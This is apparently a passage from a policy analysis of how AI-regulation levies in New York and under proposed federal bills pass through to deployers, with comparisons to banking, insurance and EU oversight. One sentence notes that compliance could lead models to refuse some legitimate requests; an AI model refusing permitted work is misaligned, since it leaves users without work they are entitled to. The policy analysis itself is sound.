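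A nuclear plant that sells in a wholesale market can't ask a commission for higher rates to cover the fee. The market price usually depends on the most expensive power station needed to meet demand, which is often a gas plant that pays no nuclear fee. The nuclear plant also owes the same amount however much it produces, so the fee doesn't change the lowest price at which it would sell power. Its owner bears the cost unless the fee contributes to the plant's closing, which could raise market prices later. This comparison is based on how the two kinds of plant earn money, not on a study of electricity prices.

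### What made the difference

Charges on each transaction were the easiest to pass on. A broker can calculate each customer's share of the SEC fee to a fraction of a cent, but there is no obvious way to divide a fixed fee for a reactor or an annual levy on a developer among customers.

A company can also pass on a charge more easily if its rivals pay it too. Every US stock exchange owes the Section 31 fee, so an investor can't avoid it by choosing another exchange. A nuclear plant in a wholesale market, by contrast, competes with gas plants that don't pay its fee. Meta started passing such charges on to advertisers only after Google and Amazon had done so for years, which suggests that companies may hesitate to go first.

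Listing a charge separately on invoices makes it easy to introduce, but can also make it easier to remove. Google dropped its 2.5% Canadian surcharge in July 2025, months before Canada repealed the tax in March 2026. If Google had included the surcharge in its ordinary prices, advertisers would have had trouble telling whether it had been removed.

Exempting small companies from a tax doesn't protect them if they buy from a company that pays it. When Amazon's *Update to digital services fee starting March 20* announced a 3% fee on more cross-border sales in 2026, one seller replied that a business of its size wouldn't owe Britain's digital services tax directly until it reached £25 million. A startup below New York's revenue threshold could also pay part of the levy when it buys access to a larger developer's model.

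### How this applies to AI prices

The fall in model prices that Demirer and colleagues found could easily hide a small levy. If a developer planned to cut a price from $10 to $7 per million tokens, it might charge $7.01 with a levy of 0.143%. Customers would pay the levy and still see their price fall by about 30%. A deployer's total bill could also rise for reasons unrelated to the levy, such as switching to a more capable model or generating more text.

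The OpenRouter data suggest that competition from cheap open-weight models won't force developers to absorb such a small charge. But Amazon's low fees in Italy suggest that a company trying to gain customers may choose to absorb one anyway.

Free users complicate the calculation, because a developer can't add a percentage to a price of zero. It could recover the fee from paying customers or allow free users fewer requests. Fewer requests would leave free users worse off, but a study of prices wouldn't measure that loss.

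Fixed-price contracts protect businesses mainly by delaying price increases. A hospital that has agreed on a price for two years may not have to pay more until the contract ends, just as Amazon's Spanish sellers paid the old fees until the next price list. Contracts that charge by usage offer less protection because they often let the supplier change its published prices with notice.

Business software contracts commonly quote prices before tax and let the supplier add sales tax or VAT. A levy that the law charges a developer for being regulated isn't a tax on the customer's purchase, so a clause that covers only taxes on the sale probably wouldn't let the developer add the levy to the bill. A broader clause covering "government charges" or "regulatory costs" might. A deployer negotiating a contract now could ask for a clause that limits any surcharge to its share of the actual levy and ends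 the surcharge when the levy ends.

No developer appears to have announced a surcharge for AI regulation by early December 2026, but some already have the billing systems for one. Google, which trains frontier models, charges a "Regulatory Operating Cost" on ads shown in Turkey to cover the cost of complying with regulations in general. Meta's new location fees will cover other government-imposed levies as well as digital taxes, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Meta to charge advertisers a fee to offset Europe's digital taxes* (2026). These fees apply to ads, but either company could bill AI customers similarly.

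### Other regulatory costs

The levy may be one of the smaller costs that regulation creates for deployers. The table uses invented figures for a business that spends $1 million a year on models.

| Cost | Assumption | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | The developer passes on 0.143% of revenue in full | $1,430 a year |
| Private assessor, smaller developer | $8 million a year, passed on in full by a developer with $2 billion in revenue | $4,000 a year |
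| Private assessor, larger developer | The same $8 million, passed on by a developer with $60 billion in revenue | $133 a year |
| Delayed release | A model that would cut the bill by 10% arrives a month late | $8,300 once |
| Contract review | Ten hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour | $5,000 once |
| Extra testing | Two weeks of work by an engineer who costs $200,000 a year | $7,700 each time |

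A developer would be less likely to pass on the assessor's fee in full than the table assumes, because the fee is fixed. The deployer pays its own lawyers and engineers directly, so the developer absorbs none of that cost.

Some of this work is already starting. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting duties and to strengthen their own testing and oversight. He also suggests they consider limiting AI systems' permissions and setting up ways to suspend them. Many companies would have good reason to do this without any new law, so it would be wrong to count all of it as a cost of regulation.

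A delay could cost a deployer much more than the table suggests if its product depended on the new model, or it could save the deployer money by allowing a serious fault to be caught. Regulation can also affect quality. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected that complying with EU rules might make some AI products more expensive or less useful. They also expected demand for some of these products to be fairly inelastic, so customers would accept much of either change. A deployer that checked only for higher prices would not notice if a model began refusing some legitimate requests.

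### Using New York's first levies as a test

New York's levy will give economists a chance to observe an AI developer's response. Following the method of the Amazon study, they could:

1. Record prices before the law takes effect, including discounts on a sample of real contracts.
2. Find out how much each developer owes, when it learned the amount, and how the state divided the bill.
3. Track the price of the same version of each model, so that a better model at a higher price doesn't look like pass-through.
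4. Compare developers that pay with those below the $500 million threshold.
5. Continue for at least two years, to include contract renewals and late surcharges like Meta's.

New York's levy has no comparison group as good as those in the Amazon study, where Germany had the same marketplace without the tax and Amazon sold identical products itself. Developers usually publish one price for the whole country, so a customer in Ohio could pay as much of New York's levy as one in Manhattan. Startups below the threshold are also an imperfect comparison, because they might change their prices when they are running out of money or when a larger rival raises its prices.

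The small size of the charge is an even bigger obstacle. If New York's office cost $5 million a year and developers had $140 billion in combined revenue, the charge would average about 0.0036% of revenue. That would add roughly a tenth of a cent to a price of $30 per million tokens, and a developer that rounds its prices to the nearest cent or dollar might not change them.

If the prices of individual models typically varied by 20% from one period to the next for unrelated reasons, a simple test would need about 250 million independent price changes to have an 80% chance of detecting full pass-through. For the 0.143% national levy, it would need about 150,000. Both are far more than the AI market could supply. Langenmayr and Muddasani studied taxes of 2% or 3%, with between 2.2 and 3.6 million price observations for each country, and their estimates of pass-through still had wide ranges.

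A study that found no price increase therefore wouldn't prove that developers had absorbed the levy. It could rule out large increases, such as if every developer that paid the levy had raised prices by 5% and the others hadn't raised theirs.

Explicit surcharges would be much easier to study. The state office could ask developers to report any surcharge, and how much it raised, in their disclosure statements. This would show whether a developer had collected more than it owed, though it wouldn't reveal changes in ordinary prices.

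## National and state oversight: who pays under each division of powers

A single small state levy would barely raise the price of a model, but several on top of a national levy would raise it more. Congress can decide whether states may charge state levies.

### Three state laws and three sources of money

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that give frontier developers similar duties: to publish a safety framework, describe each new model and report serious incidents. The states fund their oversight from different sources.

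California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025). The law relies on existing offices, with developers reporting incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general taking violators to court. The law imposes no levy, so California's taxpayers pay for the staff. Using existing offices made the system quick to set up, but the Office of Emergency Services has to divide its staff's time between AI incidents and emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes.

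New York charges large developers to fund a dedicated office. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) requires developers to hire auditors and pay them directly starting in 2028. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but doesn't explicitly give any state agency the power to write more detailed rules.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) points out that Illinois also has a register like New York's, on which large developers keep their ownership and business details up to date. It is less clear who pays to run it.

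| State | Who pays for the state's own work | Who pays for outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California | Taxpayers, through existing offices | The law requires none |
| New York | Large developers for the office; the law is unclear about court cases | The law requires none |
| Illinois | Unclear | Large developers, from 2028 |

The Illinois audits could cost a deployer as much as a small levy. If each of the five developers in the earlier example paid $2 million for an audit, the total would be $10 million, or 0.007% of their combined $140 billion in revenue. If the developers passed it all on, a deployer would pay about $71 more per $1 million of model spending.

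### Would New York's levy survive?

Preemption means that national law displaces state law on the same matter. The proposals in Congress differ a lot in how much state law they would displace.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act went furthest, and would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, including existing ones. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. Bullock thinks courts would read it more broadly and also apply it to laws such as Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

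New York's levy would almost certainly have stopped for those three years. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal center from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If Congress had passed the draft but never appropriated that money, developers would have had an underfunded national regulator and no state regulators.

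The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is narrower but has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk.

New York could argue that a bill for office expenses isn't a substantive obligation in any of these areas, but winning that argument might not help much. The state can charge only for administering its own law, which is mostly about disclosures and incident reports. Without those requirements, the office would have very little work to bill for. The register is also at risk, because the clause covers some requirements that developers register before training or releasing a model.

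The word "new" might preserve more state law. If it means duties adopted after the federal law, New York's law would survive as long as it was adopted first. But the bill stops states from enforcing such duties as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A court doesn't have to follow a sponsor's summary, but this one makes it harder for New York to defend that reading of "new".

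Trahan's November revision would replace this clause with a federal minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides which laws are "more protective".

New York might not pass that test, because its law is weaker than the July bill in some ways. It requires no audits, and it counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed, while the July bill counts the theft itself. Both laws give developers 72 hours to report. New York is stricter mainly in whom it covers, since a company with $500 million in revenue has the heavier duties however little it spends on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*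 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision expands incident reporting, which would make New York's rules look weaker still.

If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it could rule against New York's. If it compared them clause by clause, parts of New York's law would probably survive, along with a smaller levy to pay for them. The safest way for New York to keep its levy would be to add stricter duties, such as audits, which would also increase the levy.

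Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act wouldn't preempt stronger state laws either, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | New York's levy | Who funds state enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Suspended for three years | State taxpayers |
| July FRONTIER Act | Probably reduced to almost nothing | State taxpayers |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Survives if the duties it pays for are stronger than the federal ones | Developers for New York's office; taxpayers in states without a levy |
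| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Survives at least where New York's law is stronger | As above |

The Trump administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president can't eliminate state laws this way. Even so, losing a large grant could cost New York more than its levy raises.

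### Enforcement without a budget

Under the July bill, a state attorney general could still opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The bill provides no money for this. The federal registration fee covers only registration, and New York's levy covers only New York's law, so neither could fund a state lawsuit under the federal bill.

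A state would spend $1 million a year on a team of five lawyers and engineers at a full cost of $200,000 each. A single penalty could cover that, but the bill's penalty clauses don't specify whether the state would keep the money. The state could also lose control of its case, because its suit would be put on hold if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. A state with a tight budget might reasonably opt in to read the reports and leave lawsuits to others.

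### What deployers pay directly

Preempting state rules for developers would do little to reduce deployers' own compliance costs. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), even the June draft would leave in place many state rules on how businesses use AI, including those on employment, privacy, health care and consumer protection. The July bill explicitly lets states keep regulating deployers.

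These rules can cost a deployer far more than a levy. A $5,000 legal review in each of ten states would cost the hospital's software vendor $50,000, while the national levy would add $1,430 to $1 million of model spending.

Preemption could even add to these costs. State lawmakers who can't regulate developers may regulate hospitals and vendors instead, because they still have that power. The power has limits, since a rule that hospitals may buy models only from developers that publish an audit is really a rule for developers. Bullock cites California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court struck it down because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, a power that federal law reserved to the federal government. But the July bill would let a state set conditions for its own purchases, so New York could probably still demand an audit before buying a model for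 a state hospital.

### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose a national regulator costs $200 million a year and a state office costs $20 million. Suppose also that every developer pays every levy in proportion to its revenue and passes on the average rate in full to its customers.

| Arrangement | Total levies | Share of $140 billion revenue | Added to $1 million of model spending |
|---|---|---|---|
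| National regulator only | $200 million | 0.143% | $1,430 |
| National regulator and one state office | $220 million | 0.157% | $1,570 |
| National regulator and ten state offices | $400 million | 0.286% | $2,860 |
| One national levy shared with ten states | $200 million | 0.143% | $1,430 |

In the last case, the national regulator keeps $170 million and gives each state $3 million. This is cheaper only because the states do much less. They use the national regulator's test results and spend their money following up local problems. If each state wanted a full $20 million office and the national regulator still needed its $200 million, the shared levy would have to be $400 million. A compromise that gave each state $5 million on top of the national regulator's full budget would cost $250 million, or about $1,790 per $1 million.

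Ten state offices are plausible. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that had the same computing threshold as New York's law and failed this year after the White House opposed it. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again. But Utah would have used an existing state office, as California does, so a new state law doesn't always mean a new levy.

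The industry's estimates of what state laws cost are much larger than any of these levies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Ten state offices would cost developers $2 billion over ten years, so if state laws do slow adoption that much, it will be because of their requirements rather than their fees.

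### Paying for another state's regulator

Because developers usually charge one price nationwide, customers in other states could pay most of New York's levy. Suppose customers in New York account for 10% of the developers' $140 billion in revenue. If New York charges $20 million and developers raise all their prices equally, New York's customers pay $2 million and everyone else pays $18 million. An Ohio vendor that spends $1 million on models pays $143 toward a New York office that Ohio voters have no say over.

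Economists call it tax exporting when a tax falls mostly on people who live outside the place that sets it. Hotel taxes are a familiar example, since visitors pay most of them and can't vote in the city that sets them. A state that charges AI developers a fee exports most of the cost whether or not they raise their prices, because most of their customers and shareholders live in other places.

This gives New York a reason to spend too much. If an extra official costs $300,000 a year, customers in New York pay only $30,000 of that, so hiring one can look worthwhile to the state's lawmakers even if the work is worth far less than the salary.

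But the benefits cross state lines as well. If New York's office gets a developer to fix a dangerous fault, the hospital in Ohio also has a safer model. A state that had to bear the whole cost would probably spend too little on such work, since most of the benefit would go to people in other states. Exporting part of the cost partly corrects for that. Exporting the cost is harder to defend when the work mainly helps the state that does it, such as training New York's own agencies to use AI.

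Tax exporting can also spread. If ten states each had 5% of the customers and a $20 million office, customers in each of those states would pay $10 million in total toward the ten offices, half the cost of their own state's office. Customers in the other forty states and abroad would pay the remaining $100 million. Lawmakers in those forty states might conclude they should set up their own offices.

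A developer could avoid this by adding a surcharge only for New York customers, as Google does for ads shown in some countries. Recovering $20 million from $14 billion of New York sales would take a surcharge of 0.143%, so a New York deployer would pay as much for the state office as for the national regulator. Developers may not think such a small surcharge is worth the extra billing work. A customer with offices in several states could also avoid it by buying access through an office outside New York.

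The US Constitution may limit state levies like this. When a state taxes interstate business, the Supreme Court has often asked what would happen if every state did the same. If all fifty states charged $20 million each, they would collect $1 billion, and a developer operating nationwide would pay fifty times while one operating in a single state would pay once. New York could reduce this legal risk by dividing its levy among developers according to their revenue in New York. Customers outside New York would still bear part of the cost, because the levy would still total $20 million and prices would still be the same everywhere.

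### Banks can choose their regulator

American banking has had both national and state regulators since the Civil War. A bank can get a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a state charter. The OCC charges the banks it supervises and gets no money from Congress. State banking departments mostly charge the banks they charter.

A state bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), but these agencies don't bill most state banks for routine examinations. A state bank therefore pays directly for only part of its supervision, while a national bank pays for all of it. The OCC has long complained that this makes state charters artificially cheap.

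In 2004, JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved their main American banks from New York charters to national ones, so New York's banking department lost two of its biggest payers. That department later became part of the Department of Financial Services, which will collect the AI levy. Fees weren't the only reason to move. The OCC had just exempted national banks from many state laws, which made a national charter more attractive to a bank operating in many states. A regulator may also be lenient to keep a payer that can leave, as the Office of Thrift Supervision was with Washington Mutual.

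Some of the best evidence on how national and state oversight compare comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014). Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the paper could compare how each treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often. More banks failed in states where the gap was larger. The paper attributes the gap partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources, and finds no support for the idea that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job there.

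An AI developer has less choice than a bank, because it can't avoid New York's levy by moving its head office to Texas. New York examiners also have little reason to go easy on a San Francisco developer to protect their own state's economy, although California examiners might do so.

Congress could accidentally give AI developers the same choice that banks have between national and state regulators. If it offered an optional national license that exempted developers from state rules, state offices would lose fee income whenever the national regulator seemed more lenient or less expensive. The national regulator would then have a reason to be lenient or lower its fees to attract developers. Congress could avoid this by making the license compulsory or by making developers pay the same total in fees whether or not they took it.

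### Insurers answer to the states

A 1945 law leaves insurance regulation mostly to the states, so insurance has no general national regulator. State insurance departments get much of their money from insurers, through license fees, examination charges and, in some states, levies. States also tax insurance premiums. Those taxes raise far more than it costs to regulate insurance, and most of the money goes to general spending.

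Insurance shows that fifty regulators can oversee one industry without each repeating all the others' work. An insurer's home state usually leads the examination of its finances, and other states rely on the result. If every state sent its own team, policyholders would end up paying for the same examination many times.

A state can also more easily keep the cost of supervising insurers within its borders. Insurers set prices state by state, so they can include Ohio's charges in Ohio premiums. New York charges its home-state insurers for their supervision in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. Most states also have retaliatory taxes. If Ohio charges New York's insurers more than New York charges Ohio's, New York raises its charge on Ohio's insurers to match. This discourages states from treating other states' insurers as an easy source of revenue.

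Retaliation wouldn't work nearly as well for AI. Most of the large American developers are based in a few states, so Ohio could tax them and California would have no Ohio developers to tax in return. The home-state rule would also give California the lead on most examinations. That might be efficient, but the state with the most jobs and tax revenue to lose would be supervising the industry for the whole country.

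### The EU splits the work by type of company

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with those models, and many of the businesses that use them. If a hospital uses software built on one of these models, for example, the Commission supervises the model's developer, while a national authority would usually supervise the hospital and its software vendor.

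Under the EU AI Act, neither the EU nor its member states charge developers a levy, so the Act offers other countries no model for one. The EU's general budget pays for the Commission's work, and each member state must give its own authority adequate money and staff. Companies selling some high-risk products must pay for a check by an approved private body. A German hospital therefore supports AI oversight mainly through taxes and the price of its software.

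The weakness is that 27 governments must each fund their own authority. A country that underfunds its authority saves its taxpayers money, but the faulty products it misses can be sold across the EU. Under the Act, national authorities can consult a central panel of scientific experts, though they may have to pay fees for the advice. An American state could similarly buy tests from a national laboratory, which would cost far less than building its own.

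The July FRONTIER Act would divide responsibilities in a similar way, putting developers under national rules and deployers under state ones. This division is harder to make in practice, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws don't clearly separate development from deployment. If the hospital's note-taking software records a drug allergy the patient doesn't have, the fault may lie in the model, in the vendor's instructions to it or in how the hospital used it. A regulator that can question only one of the developer, the vendor and the hospital may never find out which.

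### Is a second regulator worth paying for?

The sponsors of the July bill wanted "a uniform national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A revenue threshold exempts small developers from the levy, but it does less to help a small deployer facing ten sets of rules.

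Staffing is a bigger problem than money. Ten state offices with 20 specialists each would need 200 people from the same small pool that the developers and the national regulator are hiring from. Bullock doubts that states could do the most technical work at all, and points out that federal agencies, after decades of running complex programs, can write detailed rules in a way no state can match.

Fiefia, speaking on the same panel as Schruers, called the states "laboratories of democracy". There is good evidence for this in AI, since Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency rules were copied almost word for word from California's law. Fiefia also objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI". By that reasoning, the July bill's permanent ban would be worse, although it covers fewer laws.

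States can also provide oversight if the federal regulator falls short. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this argument against the June draft, and the federal center's recent troubles support it. A $20 million office in New York would have twice the center's current budget.

But each additional state office adds much less protection than the one before. The first might notice an incident report that a distracted national regulator had ignored, while the tenth would mostly reread what nine others had already read and still add the same $143 to a deployer's bill. Two or three well-staffed state offices, preferably in states with different politics, would probably provide most of the protection.

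### Credits, joint examinations and shared revenue

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* already lets the office reduce duplication by accepting a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The developer then follows the federal rule and sends New York a copy of each report. This saves the developer some paperwork but doesn't entitle it to a discount on the levy, which would fall only if the office's costs did.

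A credit would reduce the bill directly by letting developers subtract what they pay to states from what they owe the national regulator. The credit needs a cap, because with ten state levies of $20 million each, a full credit would come to $200 million and leave the national regulator with nothing.

Even a capped credit could encourage new state levies. The federal estate tax used to give a credit for state death taxes, and every state eventually had a tax that qualified for it, since this cost the state's residents nothing extra. If Congress allowed credits worth 10% of the national levy, states would have the same reason to claim a share of the $20 million, even if they had no oversight to spend it on. Congress could limit this by giving credit only for specific work that the national regulator would otherwise have to do, such as investigating an incident.

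Joint examinations reduce the total cost. Federal and state bank examiners can take turns examining a healthy state bank or examine it together. For AI, the national regulator could run the tests and invite state officials to take part. If ten states each sent two people, at a full cost of $200,000 per person, they would spend $4 million in total, compared with $200 million for ten separate offices. New York's office can already share incident reports and developers' risk summaries with other government bodies. Joint work might also make each side stricter, because it would be harder for officials to overlook a problem in front of a colleague from another government.

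The risk is that all ten states would rely on the same test, and so would miss any dangerous capability that the national laboratory missed. States could keep a small budget for tests of their own choosing, so that at least some testing was independent.

Under shared revenue, as in the fourth case, each developer would get a single bill. Tax exporting would largely end, because Congress would set the total for the whole country. Congress would also have to decide how to divide the states' $30 million. Equal shares would give Wyoming as much as California, while shares based on population would give money to states that do no AI oversight. Paying for completed work, such as a joint examination or an investigation, would avoid both problems, but a state would need money to hire staff before it could do the work.

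Shared revenue also makes state offices a weaker backstop if Congress neglects the national regulator. If Congress cut the levy that funds both, they would lose money at the same time. One solution is to suspend the states' power to charge developers only while the states receive their share of the levy. If a state's share fell below, say, $3 million, it could charge developers again the following year.
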